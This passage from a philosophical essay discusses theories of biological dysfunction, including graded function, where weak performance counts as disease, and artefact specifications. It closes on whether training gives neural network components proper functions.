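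In a 2019 book, Garson added the condition that a dysfunction must come from a thing's own constitution. An unplugged toaster cannot heat its coils and a blindfolded eye cannot see, but neither is broken. He and Fagerberg now think that this condition is unnecessary. They say that the toaster's function is to heat its coils when someone presses the lever *and* the toaster has power, so an unplugged toaster that stays cold is doing what it should. On this view, every failure of function is a dysfunction. A response can fail only by being absent when the conditions for it hold or by occurring when they do not, as when a toaster heats up in a cardboard box in the attic.

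Distinguishing misses from false alarms helps describe partial failure. A nerve cell that misses a fifth of its signals has a different fault from one that also fires when there is no signal. Deciding which conditions belong in the description is difficult. A toaster with a burnt-out coil would heat up if it had power and an intact coil, so with enough conditions nothing would count as failing. There has to be a reason to include the power supply but leave out the coil.

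### Functions as selected dispositions

In 2024, Fabian Hundertmark and Marlene van den Bos proposed a theory that treats functions as selected dispositions, which makes such conditions part of every function. A thing can have a disposition without showing it. A dry sugar cube, for example, is soluble because it would dissolve in water. On their theory, a trait has the biological function of doing F if and only if selection favoured it because it had the disposition to do F. An individual item is dysfunctional with respect to F if selection favoured items of its type for doing F and this one lacks the disposition.

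This scheme easily covers responses, such as the pineal gland's function of making melatonin when the light dims. It also covers distant effects, because a frog's tongue mechanism can have dispositions both to shoot the tongue out and to catch flies. Since one disposition can show itself in many ways, an item can have the function of doing something that none of its ancestors did in exactly that form.

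The theory also allows for degrees. One wine glass is more fragile than another if, roughly, it would break in more of the situations it might be in. Selection does not require perfect reliability, only enough to give an advantage. Hundertmark and van den Bos therefore suppose that, while selection was at work, items of the type had the disposition to some degree X. If X is 1, they did F in every relevant situation, and if X is 0, they did it in none. X then serves as the standard for later items. Writing d for the degree to which a present item has the disposition, the theory gives three cases:

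- d ≥ X: the item is not dysfunctional.
- 0 < d < X: it is partly dysfunctional.
- d = 0: it is completely dysfunctional.

Suppose that ancestral items did F in 80 of every 100 relevant situations. According to Hundertmark and van den Bos, a present item that also succeeds 80 times is not dysfunctional, although they call each of its 20 failures a "malfunction", a word they use only for single occasions. An item that succeeds 60 times is partly dysfunctional. The ancestral success rate for sperm is minute, so a sperm that matches it is not dysfunctional.

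Because X comes from the past, it does not fall when everybody gets worse. Dong and Piccinini discuss an imagined pneumonia pandemic that stops most lungs from supplying oxygen properly. If present lungs set the standard, failing lungs might come to count as normal, whereas with X as the standard, most people would have dysfunctional lungs.

Hundertmark and van den Bos illustrate partial dysfunction with a keyboard on which two keys respond only to a very light touch, and with a swollen nose that warms and moistens the air less than it should. They claim that other selected-effects theories cannot describe such cases, because those theories are about what traits did, not what they would do. This claim seems too strong, since Garson's 2019 definition already mentioned what a trait *cannot* do, and abilities come in degrees as much as dispositions do. Garson could have graded the ability and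 reached the same three cases. Their theory is more distinctive in taking the level of performance, as well as the function, from history.

### Dysfunction without a defect

Hundertmark and van den Bos also reject the idea that a dysfunction must have an internal cause. They think it matters less whether an obstacle is inside or outside than whether it is stable. An unplugged toaster is fine, but they find this less clear for a toaster that needs a 634-volt socket, or for a modern toaster 300 years ago. A crumb that jams the ejector is inside the toaster, but nobody calls the toaster broken when a shake would clear it. Similarly, someone who has just stepped off a fast merry-go-round loses their balance because fluid is still moving in the inner ear, but nothing is wrong with the ear.

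They turn this into a rule. If a factor that affects whether a disposition shows itself was stable during selection, it also affects whether an item *has* the disposition. Light varied during selection, so a blindfolded eye can still have the disposition to see. But biting flies' dislike of stripes was constant, so if the flies evolved to ignore stripes, zebras' stripes would lose their disposition to deter them, even if the zebras stayed the same. This would be a contextual dysfunction, whereas a dysfunction that comes from the item's own make-up is a defect. If the flies became only half as reluctant to land, the contextual dysfunction would be partial.

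Their human example is seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse hypothesises that selection favoured low mood because it saves energy when effort is likely to do more harm than good, for example when a winter hunt would burn more calories than it brought in. In a modern city, the mechanism still performs its near function of lowering mood when the days get shorter, but it no longer serves its distant function because food is plentiful and staying in brings no benefit. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists the condition and describes mental disorders as reflecting a dysfunction, so if Nesse is right, at least one recognised dysfunction is contextual.

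Neither example is conclusive. A zebra born with faint or smeared stripes would have an ordinary defect, although Hundertmark and van den Bos say that stripes could fail only because of a change in the flies. Someone who accepts Nesse's hypothesis about low mood could conclude that the manual is wrong to call the condition a disorder.

Fagerberg and Garson would object more generally that counting failures of distant effects as dysfunctions classifies healthy people as ill. Their example is a passenger frightened by a horror film on a plane. Fear prepares the body to run away, and the passenger cannot run with a seat belt fastened, but is obviously not sick. The stability rule deals with this case, because the belt will come off. Where the surroundings have changed for good, the word "defect" can draw most of the distinction that Fagerberg and Garson want "dysfunction" to draw. Stripes that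 no longer deter flies do less than they used to, but they have no defect for a vet to repair.

The rule is unclear about which factors count as stable. Hundertmark and van den Bos say that a permanently attached iron blindfold would make the eyes dysfunctional. But the light reaching animals' eyes varied throughout their evolution, at least every night, and under the rule a factor that varied doesn't affect whether an eye has its disposition. They could reply that the regular return of light was stable, but then the answer depends on whether one describes the factor as "light at this moment" or "light on most days". Stability also comes in degrees, and a blindfold can stay on for anything from an hour to a lifetime.

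### Counting situations

Both d and X are shares of "relevant" situations. An item could be in endlessly many situations, so a share has no meaning until someone decides how to weight them.

The choice of weighting can reverse a comparison. Suppose one heart always keeps up with the body at rest but never during hard exercise, and another keeps up 80% of the time in both conditions. If we weight situations by time and the body is at rest for 90% of the day, the first heart scores 0.9 and the second 0.8. If rest and exercise count equally, the first scores 0.5 and the second still scores 0.8. X also changes with the weighting, so a heart can be above the standard on one weighting and below it on another.

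A selection-based theory would most naturally weight each situation by how often ancestors met it, but selection also depends on what was at stake. One escape from a predator may have mattered more than many uneventful days. If we give dangerous situations extra weight, however, the score mixes severity with reliability. Ancestral frequencies may also be a poor guide to how well a part will work now, since a nose that evolved in cold air may now breathe heated indoor air in winter. Hundertmark and van den Bos call their treatment of degrees a sketch and do not choose a weighting.

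Counting situations also leaves out how *much* a part does. Mr. Smith's heart pumps weakly in every situation he is in, so, taken literally, its disposition to pump is complete and d is 1. The swollen nose has the same problem if it warms every breath a little less than it should. Putting an amount into the function, such as pumping at least five litres a minute, would give a heart that always pumps 4.9 litres the same zero as a heart that has stopped. It would be better to average the amount pumped over the weighted situations and compare that with the ancestral average. But an average still hides the pattern of failure, as it did with the three warehouse detectors that each found 90% of the people.

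### Which past level?

Selection needs variation, so past items must have had the disposition to different degrees, but Hundertmark and van den Bos write as if they all had it to the same degree. Suppose equal numbers of ancestral hearts met the body's demands in 50%, 70% and 90% of situations, and a present heart does so in 60%.

If X is the lowest ancestral level, the present heart is fine, but a few weak ancestors that happened to survive set the standard for all hearts. If X is the average, 70%, the present heart is partly dysfunctional, and so were the hearts of a third of its ancestors. If X is the highest level, two-thirds of the ancestral hearts were dysfunctional even while selection favoured hearts for pumping. The average fits best with Franssen's point that selection depends on a trait's average contribution. But one could argue for the level of the winning variant, since present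 hearts exist because of the winners.

Another candidate is the lowest level that would still have given an advantage. The remark that a disposition need only be reliable *enough* to give an advantage suggests this level, although the definition of X does not. It can be far below the level the winners actually reached. If the winners managed 90% and their rivals 40%, a variant at 60% would also have beaten the rivals. A present heart at 60% could then do enough to have been selected, but well below what its ancestors did.

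X also depends on the period and the place. *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*, by Griffiths and Matthewson, agrees with Godfrey-Smith that only recent selection determines a trait's function. If so, X should presumably come from recent ancestors too. But recent selection can differ between neighbouring populations. Cane toads are spreading across Australia, and selection at the invasion front favours large toads that hop fast in one direction and have reduced immune function. In the settled populations behind the front, selection works against such toads. An immune response might therefore be strong enough at the front but too weak some distance behind it, with no sharp line in between.

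Griffiths and Matthewson reply that functions change gradually over time and space, and that a boundary can be blurred without being unprincipled. Their reply works even better for X than for functions, because X is a quantity and can take different values in different places. X can also vary with age. Boorse objected that selected-effects theories cannot distinguish the abilities of an 8-year-old from those of a 14-year-old, since both belong to the same lineage. Griffiths and Matthewson answer that evolutionary biologists have a detailed theory of life histories, which covers such differences.

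The value of X is hard to find. Griffiths and Matthewson argue that for many traits of medical interest it is obvious which effects recent selection has maintained. They are probably right, but knowing which effects were selected doesn't tell us how well ancestors performed. Selection clearly favoured hearts for pumping, for example, but we have no measurements of ejection fractions in Stone Age hunters. In practice, researchers would have to estimate X from healthy people alive today, which would make the historical standard much like a statistical one.

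### What the body needs now

Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, takes the standard for function from the present. He works in the organisational tradition but wants to allow for degrees, whereas Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who also work in it, treat functions as all-or-nothing. For them, a part malfunctions when the body begins to switch to a new way of running and the part does not adjust. For example, adrenaline speeds up the heart, but a stiff coronary artery fails to widen. Barandiaran objects that this leaves out an artery that restricts the flow while the body is at rest, and a nervous system that never triggers the switch.

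He starts from the variables that must stay within limits for an organism to survive, such as temperature or food reserves. In some states the organism is safe as long as nothing changes. In others, which he calls precarious, it is alive but will die unless something changes, and in terminal states no change can save it. For every precarious state there is a smallest steady change that would save the organism. He calls the whole set of these required changes the normative field.

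His model of a simple cell has two quantities, the food supply F and the cell's stock of metabolites A. When F is below about 4, A always falls to zero and the cell dies. When F is higher, A settles at a healthy level unless it was already too low to recover. A cell with A at 10 and F at 2 is well stocked but will die unless F rises, and the closer it gets to starvation, the faster F has to rise.

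A part can fall short of this requirement in three ways. It is *subfunctional* if it pushes in the right direction but too slowly. It is *malfunctional*, in a narrower sense than usual, if it pushes in the wrong direction or at random. It is *nonfunctional* if it does nothing that makes a difference, but this counts as dysfunction only when the part is needed. For example, when a body is too cold, a subfunctional mechanism warms it too slowly, a malfunctional one cools it further, and a nonfunctional one does not respond.

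The division reveals a gap in the scale from 0 to X. A mechanism that never warms a cold body scores zero, whether it does nothing or makes the body colder. Making the body colder is worse, so a scale meant to cover such cases has to include negative values.

Barandiaran's standard depends on the state of the rest of the body. A rate of eating that is enough for a well-fed animal can be subfunctional for a starving one. If the organism is safe, a part can decline a good deal without counting as dysfunctional, even if it has fallen below X. His approach is therefore better for judging whether a patient is in danger than for judging whether an organ works as well as it should.

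It also makes compensation hard to explain. If one kidney is damaged, the other works harder and the blood may be as clean as before, so nothing seems to be missing. Barandiaran replies that the extra work eventually scars the healthy kidney, and that the rest of the body, including the arrangement of the blood vessels, is built for two. This is true of kidneys, but it makes the verdict on the damaged one depend on facts about the rest of the body. On the historical standard, we can say directly that the damaged kidney filters less than its ancestors did.

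### Four ways of going wrong

In *Biological Criteria of Disease* (2017), Matthewson and Griffiths argue that an organism is in a pathological state only if something has gone wrong from a purely biological point of view. They also argue that biology has two sources of standards, which together produce four ways of going wrong. One of the four is the breakdown of a mechanism, which they call mechanism failure.

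Another of their examples is the European glow-worm. Males find females by the light the females give off, and even dim artificial light makes the females harder to find. A male in a town may fail to find one even though his eyes are good. Fagerberg and Garson think that Matthewson and Griffiths count this as a dysfunction, and they object that the male is not ill and that his eyes are working as they were selected to. They admit that the wording is ambiguous and that Matthewson and Griffiths may have meant to count only mechanism failure.

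On the selected-dispositions theory, the glow-worm has a partial contextual dysfunction. Nights were always free of artificial light while selection shaped the males' search for females, and the more lamps there are, the less of the old disposition is left. Suppose a male in a lit street finds females 60% as often as his ancestors did. A male with damaged eyes in a dark wood might also manage 60%, but turning off the lamps would help only the male in the street.

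## Where weak performance becomes dysfunction

Mr. Smith's doctors considered his heart normal at an ejection fraction of 50% and diagnosed heart failure at 20%. Schwartz uses the term "the line-drawing problem" for the task of explaining why 20% counts as dysfunction and 50% does not.

We can know that hearts are for pumping without knowing how weakly one must pump to be dysfunctional. Among healthy 70-year-old men, one who runs marathons has a much more efficient heart than one who rarely exercises. Biologists call this normal variation and accept that no species has a single correct design. But normal variation has a lower limit, and Schwartz points out that this limit is as puzzling as the function. If it sounds suspicious to say that a heart "should" pump, as though somebody had a purpose for it, it is just as suspicious to say that it "should" pump at least a certain amount.

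A good answer need not give an exact figure, but it has to explain why 20% is too low and 50% is not.

### Levels that selection favoured

Wakefield defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction, and considers a part dysfunctional when it is unable to perform the function for which it evolved. If "unable" is taken literally, Mr. Smith's heart is not dysfunctional, because it still pumps. Wakefield answers that natural selection favours a range of performance levels and that dysfunction lies outside this range. For example, some people frighten more easily than others, but he thinks the sudden terrors of panic disorder fall outside the range of fearfulness that selection favoured.

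Schwartz has two objections. The first is that selection acts only on heritable differences, and Mr. Smith's heart is weak because of damage during his life, so selection has neither favoured nor opposed its weakness. Wakefield could reply by asking whether selection would work against babies born with equally weak hearts. Schwartz's second objection is that the answer depends on which other condition theirs is compared with. If only 1% of these babies survive to have children, selection still favours their condition over one that only 0.5% survive.

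To show how general this is, Schwartz imagines five variants of a trait, whose owners have 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 offspring on average. Selection favours all but the worst in comparison with the worst, and works against all but the best in comparison with the best. One might try comparing each variant with the average of the population, since a variant becomes more common when it does better than average. But the average depends on how many individuals have each variant, as three imaginary populations show:

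| Variant | Expected offspring | Equal numbers of each (average 1.74) | 96% A, 1% each of the rest (average 0.28) | 96% E, 1% each of the rest (average 4.84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | below | below | below |
| B | 0.5 | below | above | below |
| C | 1 | below | above | below |
| D | 2 | above | above | below |
| E | 5 | above | above | above |

Variant B does equally badly in all three populations, but selection favours it in the second. Variant D would change from functional to dysfunctional just because E had spread. A fixed threshold, such as one surviving offspring per parent, would remove the dependence on rivals. But even animals with the best hearts might fall below it in a bad enough winter. Level X in the selected-dispositions theory also avoids comparison with present rivals, but somebody has to choose which past level to use.

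### Distance from the typical

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), Christopher Boorse defines health as normal functioning, where "the normality is statistical and the functions biological". A part is dysfunctional only if it falls more than a certain distance below the average for its reference class, since otherwise about half of all hearts would count as dysfunctional. Boorse says the exact distance is a matter of convention.

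The convention has limits. Schwartz remarks that a child who is taller than 60% of other children does not have dwarfism. He takes Boorse to mean that the acceptable places for the line all lie in one statistical region. If the levels form a bell curve, this region is around two standard deviations (a measure of spread) below the average, and only about 2% of cases are that low.

Schwartz calls this the frequency approach. Its basic fault is that it makes the share of dysfunctional parts almost the same in every population, even though some populations are much healthier than others.

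First, some diseases are far too common for the rule to count them as dysfunction. If a fifth of 70-year-old men had an ejection fraction of 20%, the rule would count their hearts as normal, even if all of them struggled for breath as Mr. Smith does. Schwartz gives real examples. More than 30% of dogs in some breeds have seriously malformed hips. An enlarged prostate causes serious urinary trouble in more than 17% of men over 70, and in up to 28% under looser definitions. Alzheimer's disease affects 16% of people over 85.

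Boorse added a clause under which a limitation caused by the environment is a disease, however common it is. This would cover the effects of a poison that harmed everybody. But prostate trouble, Alzheimer's disease and bad hips have no clear environmental cause, and he has since considered dropping the clause.

The opposite problem arises in healthy populations. Schwartz imagines that the ejection fractions of 20-year-old men range only from 50% to 70% and that none of these men has heart failure. If the average is 60% and the standard deviation is 4 points, the line for dysfunction, two standard deviations below the average, falls at 52%. Roughly one man in fifty would then be classed as having a dysfunctional heart, even though it does everything he needs. A treatment that raised everyone's figure by five points would also raise the line by five points, so just as many hearts would count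 as dysfunctional.

The line between weak performance and dysfunction also depends on the choice of reference class. Elselijn Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy*, points out that Boorse needs reference classes because a level of testosterone that is healthy in men is usually considered a disease in women. But she finds their role in his theory dubious. A man who has had a heart attack would look much more typical if he were compared only with other men who have had one. Boorse allows only classes based on species, sex and age, and he needs to explain why these differences can make a low level of function normal when others cannot.

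Daniel Hausman (2014) tries to save the theory by relying less on statistics. He thinks comparing how efficiently parts work matters more than separating health from pathology, and he uses statistics only to identify a healthy level. In earlier work he set the standard at what many members of the class could readily attain. A full set of sound teeth is readily attainable today, so cavities fall short of the standard even if most people have them. The standard therefore allows for common diseases, but it does not settle how far below it a part must fall to count as pathological, and Hausman doubts that drawing such a line is much use.

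Amanda Thorell (2021), in *Pathology as Reduced Efficiency*, objects that Hausman can only rank parts as better or worse, without measuring by how much. She proposes a ratio. Imagine a standard member of the reference class, give this person the part in question, and work out how much longer they could expect to live without special treatment. Then

efficiency = life expectancy with the part ÷ life expectancy with a standard part.

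Thorell's example is Curt, who is 60 and has acute myeloid leukaemia, so his bone marrow makes far too few blood cells. A standard man of his age might expect to live 20 more years. With Curt's marrow, that man would live about 0.2 more years, so the marrow's efficiency is 0.2/20, or 0.01. A part is pathological if its efficiency is at or below a constant k. Thorell holds that k should lie between 0 and 1, nearer to 1, but otherwise leaves its value to convention.

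The ratio does not depend on how many people have leukaemia, which is an advantage over Boorse's rule. It is less successful at comparing different parts, because for broken parts it mixes how badly a part works with how much the part matters to survival. Thorell rightly insists that a healthy thumb muscle does not work worse than a healthy heart just because the heart is more vital, and on her measure both score about 1. But a completely paralysed thumb muscle would also score almost 1, because the paralysis would hardly shorten anyone's life.

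### Adding consequences

Like Boorse, Schwartz uses statistics to draw the line between normal function and dysfunction, but he also considers how much harm each level of performance does. Serious consequences move the line up, so more levels count as dysfunctional. If low performance does no harm, the line moves down, perhaps so far that nobody falls below it. The worst 30% of hips in a breed of dog can therefore be dysfunctional because the dogs have trouble walking, while all the hearts in a healthy group of young men can be normal.

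Schwartz illustrates this with two imaginary brain areas, A1 and A2, that help control movement. Everybody loses cells in both areas with age, and the number of remaining cells follows a bell curve in each. Among men of 70, those in the lowest 30% for A1 have moderate symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but for A2 only the lowest 2% do. Schwartz expects doctors to call the lowest 30% of A1s dysfunctional but only the lowest 2% of A2s, and he is surely right. However, the symptoms alone would give the same two cutoffs, so the example does not show why frequency should count at all.

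Schwartz counts only consequences that significantly reduce the ability of a part, or of the whole organism, to do something that has long been standard in the species. Counting only effects on survival and reproduction would leave out too much, because a blind person in a supportive society may live as long and have as many children as anyone else, and flat feet can even save a recruit's life by keeping him out of the army. His criterion also excludes effects that people merely mind, since a healthy man with an ejection fraction of 50% might want a higher one out of vanity. Schwartz adds that most of the activities that are standard in a species, perhaps all, have been subject to natural selection. So selection helps him decide which losses matter, although it could not draw the line for Wakefield.

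Ageing is a difficult case for this proposal. It does harm, so the line might move far enough to make normal ageing a dysfunction. Schwartz replies that, on current evolutionary theories, ageing after the reproductive years is not the proper functioning of any part, so it cannot be a dysfunction. But this reply concerns the process of ageing, and the eyes of a 65-year-old do have a function. Many people of that age can no longer focus on small print. Their eyes are typical for their age but have lost an ability that has long been standard in human adults. Frequency favours calling these eyes normal, consequences favour calling them dysfunctional, and Schwartz gives no rule for weighing the two. He admits that his proposal is not an algorithm and that some arbitrariness will remain.

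### Dysfunction without symptoms

Some faults do no noticeable harm. Boorse observes that many liver cells can be pathological without detectably affecting the person. Wakefield gives the example of a few sperm that cannot swim in a man whose fertility is unaffected. If dysfunction requires bad consequences, these cells seem not to be dysfunctional.

Schwartz considers three versions of the liver case. If some cells have simply died, as cells normally do, nothing is dysfunctional. If everybody has a few cells that have mostly lost the ability to break down a certain poison, he thinks intuitions are too weak to decide. If only 2% of people have such cells, perhaps because of a virus, he is inclined to call the cells dysfunctional, although the liver as a whole works properly. The cells are equally weak in the second and third versions, so his judgment depends partly on how common such cells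 are.

Schwartz reaches this verdict by counting the cells' own loss of ability as the bad consequence. He argues that blindness is likewise a bad consequence of damage to the eyes, whether or not it shortens anyone's life. But this makes a weak performance its own consequence. Every heart at 50% pumps less than hearts typically do, and only the word "significantly" keeps that from counting as a bad consequence. Schwartz says that liver cells working at 80% of capacity have not lost a significant amount, but he concedes that the word is ambiguous. So for parts without symptoms, deciding whether a loss is significant raises the same problem of where to draw the line. His proposal is more helpful for Mr. Smith, because a doctor can detect fluid in the lungs without first deciding how much pumping is enough.

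It may be better to accept that some dysfunctions are harmless, as Wakefield (2014) does. He denies only that they are disorders. His examples include benign mutations, people who carry a disease but stay healthy, and people whose organs mirror the usual arrangement. Boorse counts harmless dysfunctions as pathological and accepts that everybody has some. Boorse (2024) recalls that he once defined a medically ideal human being as someone with no pathology at any level, and added that no such person exists. Wakefield and Boorse disagree only about what to call a person with a badly working liver cell, so they can agree on how badly the cell works.

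### The right rate in the right situation

A part can also do very little because very little is needed. Elselijn Kingma used this fact against Boorse in 2010, in an example that Thorell retells. When a woman called Carol rests after a meal, her digestive system works at full capacity. When she has fasted or is exercising, it is almost dormant. All three states are healthy, so a statistical theory has to compare her digestion with what is typical in the same situation. But suppose Carol is resting after a meal and has swallowed a poison that paralyses her digestive system. Near-dormancy is typical of people who have swallowed that poison, so by the same rule her digestion is normal.

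Boorse faces a dilemma, because fasting looks like a disease if he ignores the situation, and poisoning looks healthy if he takes it into account. The problem extends to many ordinary illnesses and injuries. Thorell lists liver failure after a paracetamol overdose, scurvy in people who lack vitamin C, and broken bones after violence, all of which are typical in the circumstances.

Justin Garson and Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations* (2014), responded by revising Boorse's theory. Their version has four parts:

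1. A function is a non-negligible contribution to survival or to inclusive fitness, which roughly means success in passing on genes, including through relatives.
2. The appropriate situations for a function are those in which the part typically makes this contribution.
3. An appropriate rate is one that makes an adequate contribution in those situations.
4. A part is dysfunctional if it is unable to perform its function at an appropriate rate in appropriate situations.

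Digestion typically helps people survive when they have food in their stomachs and are at rest. When Carol fasts or exercises, she is not in that situation, so her dormant digestion is not a sign of dysfunction. After the poisoned meal, she is resting with food in her stomach but cannot digest it at an adequate rate, so her digestive system is dysfunctional.

Hausman answered Kingma along similar lines. He argued that whether it is normal to lose an ability in some situation is a separate question from whether it is normal to lack it. Most people who drink the poison lose the ability to digest, but most people have that ability. Kingma replied in 2016 that this would make healthy pregnancy a collection of diseases, because pregnant women are less able than others to run, lift things or bend over. Thorell denies this, arguing that other women would have the same difficulties if they were pregnant,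 so all women have the same disposition, which shows itself only in those who are pregnant.

But the same argument applies to the poison. Anyone's digestion would stop if the poison were in their stomach, so Carol has the same disposition as everybody else. Thorell has to answer that the poison has changed Carol's digestive system, so that it would now stay dormant after an ordinary meal too. That is convincing if the damage lasts. If digestion starts again as soon as the poison is gone, her system seems more like a blindfolded eye, which is prevented from working but not dysfunctional.

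Garson and Piccinini's revision also helps with common diseases, since a rate can be inadequate no matter how many people share it. The meaning of "adequate" is less clear. The notice for an early version, *Functions and their Appropriate Rate of Performance*, described functions as "typical" contributions to survival or reproduction, while the published paper describes them as "non-negligible" contributions. The later wording relies less on statistics, but "non-negligible" and "adequate" both need a threshold. A reader replied to the notice that "appropriate" introduces a kind of normativity, which he thought unavoidable in biology.

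In *Teleological Functions* (2021), Piccinini describes the proper rate as the one that suits the organism's goals in the circumstances, and says he knows of no other theory of function that even begins to explain proper rates. Survival is one such goal, but it does not determine a single rate, because which heart is more adequate depends on how far ahead one looks. Thorell imagines two 20-year-old women. One has a heart that gives her a better chance of surviving the next year, while the other has a heart that gives her a better chance of surviving the next twenty years.

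Lorenzo Casini (2017), in *Malfunctions and teleology*, argues that all these repairs fail, including Hausman's. A part's function depends on how the part *would* behave in the relevant situations, and he thinks statistics about how parts typically behave cannot capture this. If he is right, statistics can at most be evidence of where the line is.

### What the rest of the body needs

Schramme agrees that statistics are only evidence. He calls the difficulty "the quantitative problem" and looks for the answer in how an organism's functions depend on one another. The heart pumps so that other organs get the amount of blood they need to do their work. A heart that supplies this amount is effective, and one that supplies less is dysfunctional. Boorse speaks of efficiency, which comes in degrees, but Schramme argues that effectiveness has a threshold, because a part either achieves the required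 effect or does not.

This explains Mr. Smith's case well. His heart kept fluid out of his lungs at 50% but does not at 20%, regardless of how many other men have weak hearts. Schramme's standard comes from an idealised model of a human being of a certain age and sex, whereas Barandiaran's comes from the present needs of one body. Researchers may use statistics to build the model, but they can also study how the organs work together.

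Schramme concedes that this does not remove the problem, since the functions that depend on the heart also have levels. Five litres a minute is enough for a resting adult but not for a running one. Which activity to consider depends on the researcher's interests, but how much blood that activity requires is then a matter of fact. Each activity has its own threshold, so a heart may be effective for sleeping but not for climbing stairs. A doctor would learn more from that than from the label "dysfunctional". But a heart that just misses a threshold and a heart that has stopped both count as ineffective, so the size of the shortfall has to be reported separately.

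Schramme excludes human interests from this biological line but lets them affect a second, clinical one. He suggests that any short sight is a biological dysfunction because the image on the retina is not sharp. Doctors can ignore mild cases because few people are bothered by them, but they might diagnose a very slight case in a professional sharpshooter. They should not diagnose a disease where there is no biological dysfunction, so a sharpshooter with normal sight who wants an eagle's eyesight is not ill. However, this limit depends on the biological line, and if researchers choose which activities the model human must be able to perform, their interests have already affected where that line falls.

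### Specifications

Machines seem to avoid these difficulties. Schwartz thinks Wakefield's approach fails because organisms, unlike his laser printer, have no designer whose intentions could settle where dysfunction begins. Suppose the printer's manufacturer specifies at least eight pages a minute, and the slowest new printers of that model run at exactly that speed. Those printers are working properly, although they might be classed as dysfunctional under a purely statistical rule.

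A specification also avoids both problems that defeat the frequency approach. If a bad batch prints seven pages a minute, every printer in it is faulty, however large the batch, and if every printer manages at least ten, none is faulty. Because the specification exists before there is a population to compare, even the first printer of a new model can be too slow. Fuentes (2023), in *Efficient Mechanisms*, reports Garson's similar observation that the first version of an artefact already has its function, whereas on a historical theory the first appearance of a biological trait does not.

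But a manufacturer can easily change a specification. If it raises the minimum from eight pages to ten, a printer that prints nine becomes faulty although nothing inside it has changed. The manufacturer might also have chosen eight only to reduce returns. Schwartz also doesn't explain what happens when the specification conflicts with the advertising or with what buyers expect. If a printer is advertised at twelve pages but its manual lists eight, and it prints ten, it is faulty according to the advertisement but not the manual.

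A specification by itself only stipulates where weak performance becomes dysfunction, but the line it sets can still be well-founded. An engineer might find that a home office has to print forty pages in five minutes before a meeting, and so specify eight pages a minute. This applies Schramme's method to a machine. The office's need justifies the line, and the specification only records that need.

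Stipulation may be less of a defect than it sounds. A later paper by Schwartz, *Reframing the Disease Debate and Defending the Biostatistical Theory* (2014), argues that philosophers who define "disease" are proposing how to use the word in future, and should not claim to be discovering what it already means. On this view, others should judge the proposal by how useful it is, and drawing a line for hearts involves a decision too. But a manufacturer has the authority to make a promise about its printers, and buyers can hold it to that promise, whereas no one has promised that hearts will reach whatever minimum ejection fraction cardiologists agree on.

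A useful specification for an unreliable device has to include a success rate, such as 99 pages in 100 without a paper jam. On Françoise Longy's theory, in *Function and Probability* (2006), having a function requires a determinate probability of performing it, in organisms and artefacts alike. Buyers can test a stated probability, but somebody still has to decide how high it should be and under what conditions. If the maker of the warehouse detector promised that it would find 95 people in 100 and it finds 90, it falls short. But if the promise assumed bright lamps and the warehouse has dim ones, finding 90 may not breach the promise.

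Printer engineers also set tolerances for individual parts, so a roller can be out of specification while the printer still meets its own. The promise that the detector will find 95 people in 100 sets no tolerances for the neurons and attention heads inside it.

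## Does training give a component a proper function?

Nobody decides what each neuron inside the warehouse detector is for. If a neuron has a proper function, that function most likely comes from training. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training can provide one. They ask whether large language models, which are networks trained to continue text, can represent the world. On teleosemantic theories, this depends on whether the models' inner states have functions, which normally come from evolution. They regard training as a form of artificial selection. Training tends to preserve arrangements of weights that make predictions more accurate, much as natural selection tends to preserve traits that help animals survive and reproduce. On their view, an arrangement's function depends on how it helps lower the loss.

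One example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time. When they edited the activity that seemed to record the board, the model's predicted moves changed too, so the model was using this record. The loss depended only on predicting moves, but keeping track of the board is a good way to predict them. If training is selection, then keeping track of the board is the function of the weights that do it.

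Goldstein and Levinstein admit that evolution and training differ in an important way, because mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. They think this doesn't matter for theories of function, because both processes create a clear goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

Natural selection and gradient descent work in opposite orders, which matters for whether training gives a component a proper function. Dark colour became common in moths because dark moths had escaped from birds. In gradient descent, the training program calculates what a slightly different weight *would* do, and then changes the weight. In the toy model with an input of 2 and a wanted output of 6, the weight moved from 1 to 1.8 before any network with a weight of 1.8 had produced an output, so nothing that a weight of 1.8 had done can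 explain how it got there. In this respect, gradient descent is more like an engineer calculating how much to file off a key.

It looks more like selection once the new weight is in place. Later steps change the weight again if another value would lower the loss, so a value that lasts does so because of its effects. Many developers also use weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step:

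new w = w − η × (slope of the loss at w + λw),

where λ sets the strength of the shrinking. With λ at 2 and a learning rate of 0.05, the toy weight settles at 2.4, where the upward push from the loss balances the decay. If the examples that need this weight stop appearing, the slope becomes zero and the weight loses a tenth of its size at every step. A weight can stay large only by continuing to lower the loss. This comes close to what the selected-effects account requires, which is that a thing is still there because of an effect it had.

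### Neurons and rocks

The traditional selected-effects account assigns functions directly only to things that reproduce or are copied, and the weights in a network have no offspring. Garson's generalised account removes this restriction by defining a function of a trait as an activity that caused the trait to reproduce more, or last longer, than its rivals in a population. Brain cells do not form families, but some outlast others because of what they do. A baby who learns that a piercing cry brings its father has acquired a behaviour with a new function. Garson argues that people accept the traditional account because it explains why traits exist and allows for malfunction. The generalised account does both, so he considers it arbitrary to insist on copying.

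Critics reply that the generalised account gives functions to rocks. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones last because they resist erosion, but nobody thinks a rock malfunctions when it crumbles. Garson first answered that these rocks are not a population, because the erosion of one does not affect the erosion of another. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks in which the harder ones grind down the softer ones. Garson replied that each rock in a pile affects only its neighbours, whereas members of a population affect many others. Peter Schulte countered with a rockfall, in which the rocks keep hitting one another as they roll down a mountain, and Brandon Conley with a rock tumbler.

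Restoring the copying requirement would not solve the problem. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that copies ball bearings. Smooth bearings are more likely to fall into certain gaps, where the machine copies them, so they soon outnumber the rough ones. Smoothness has spread by something like natural selection, but it does not seem to have a function.

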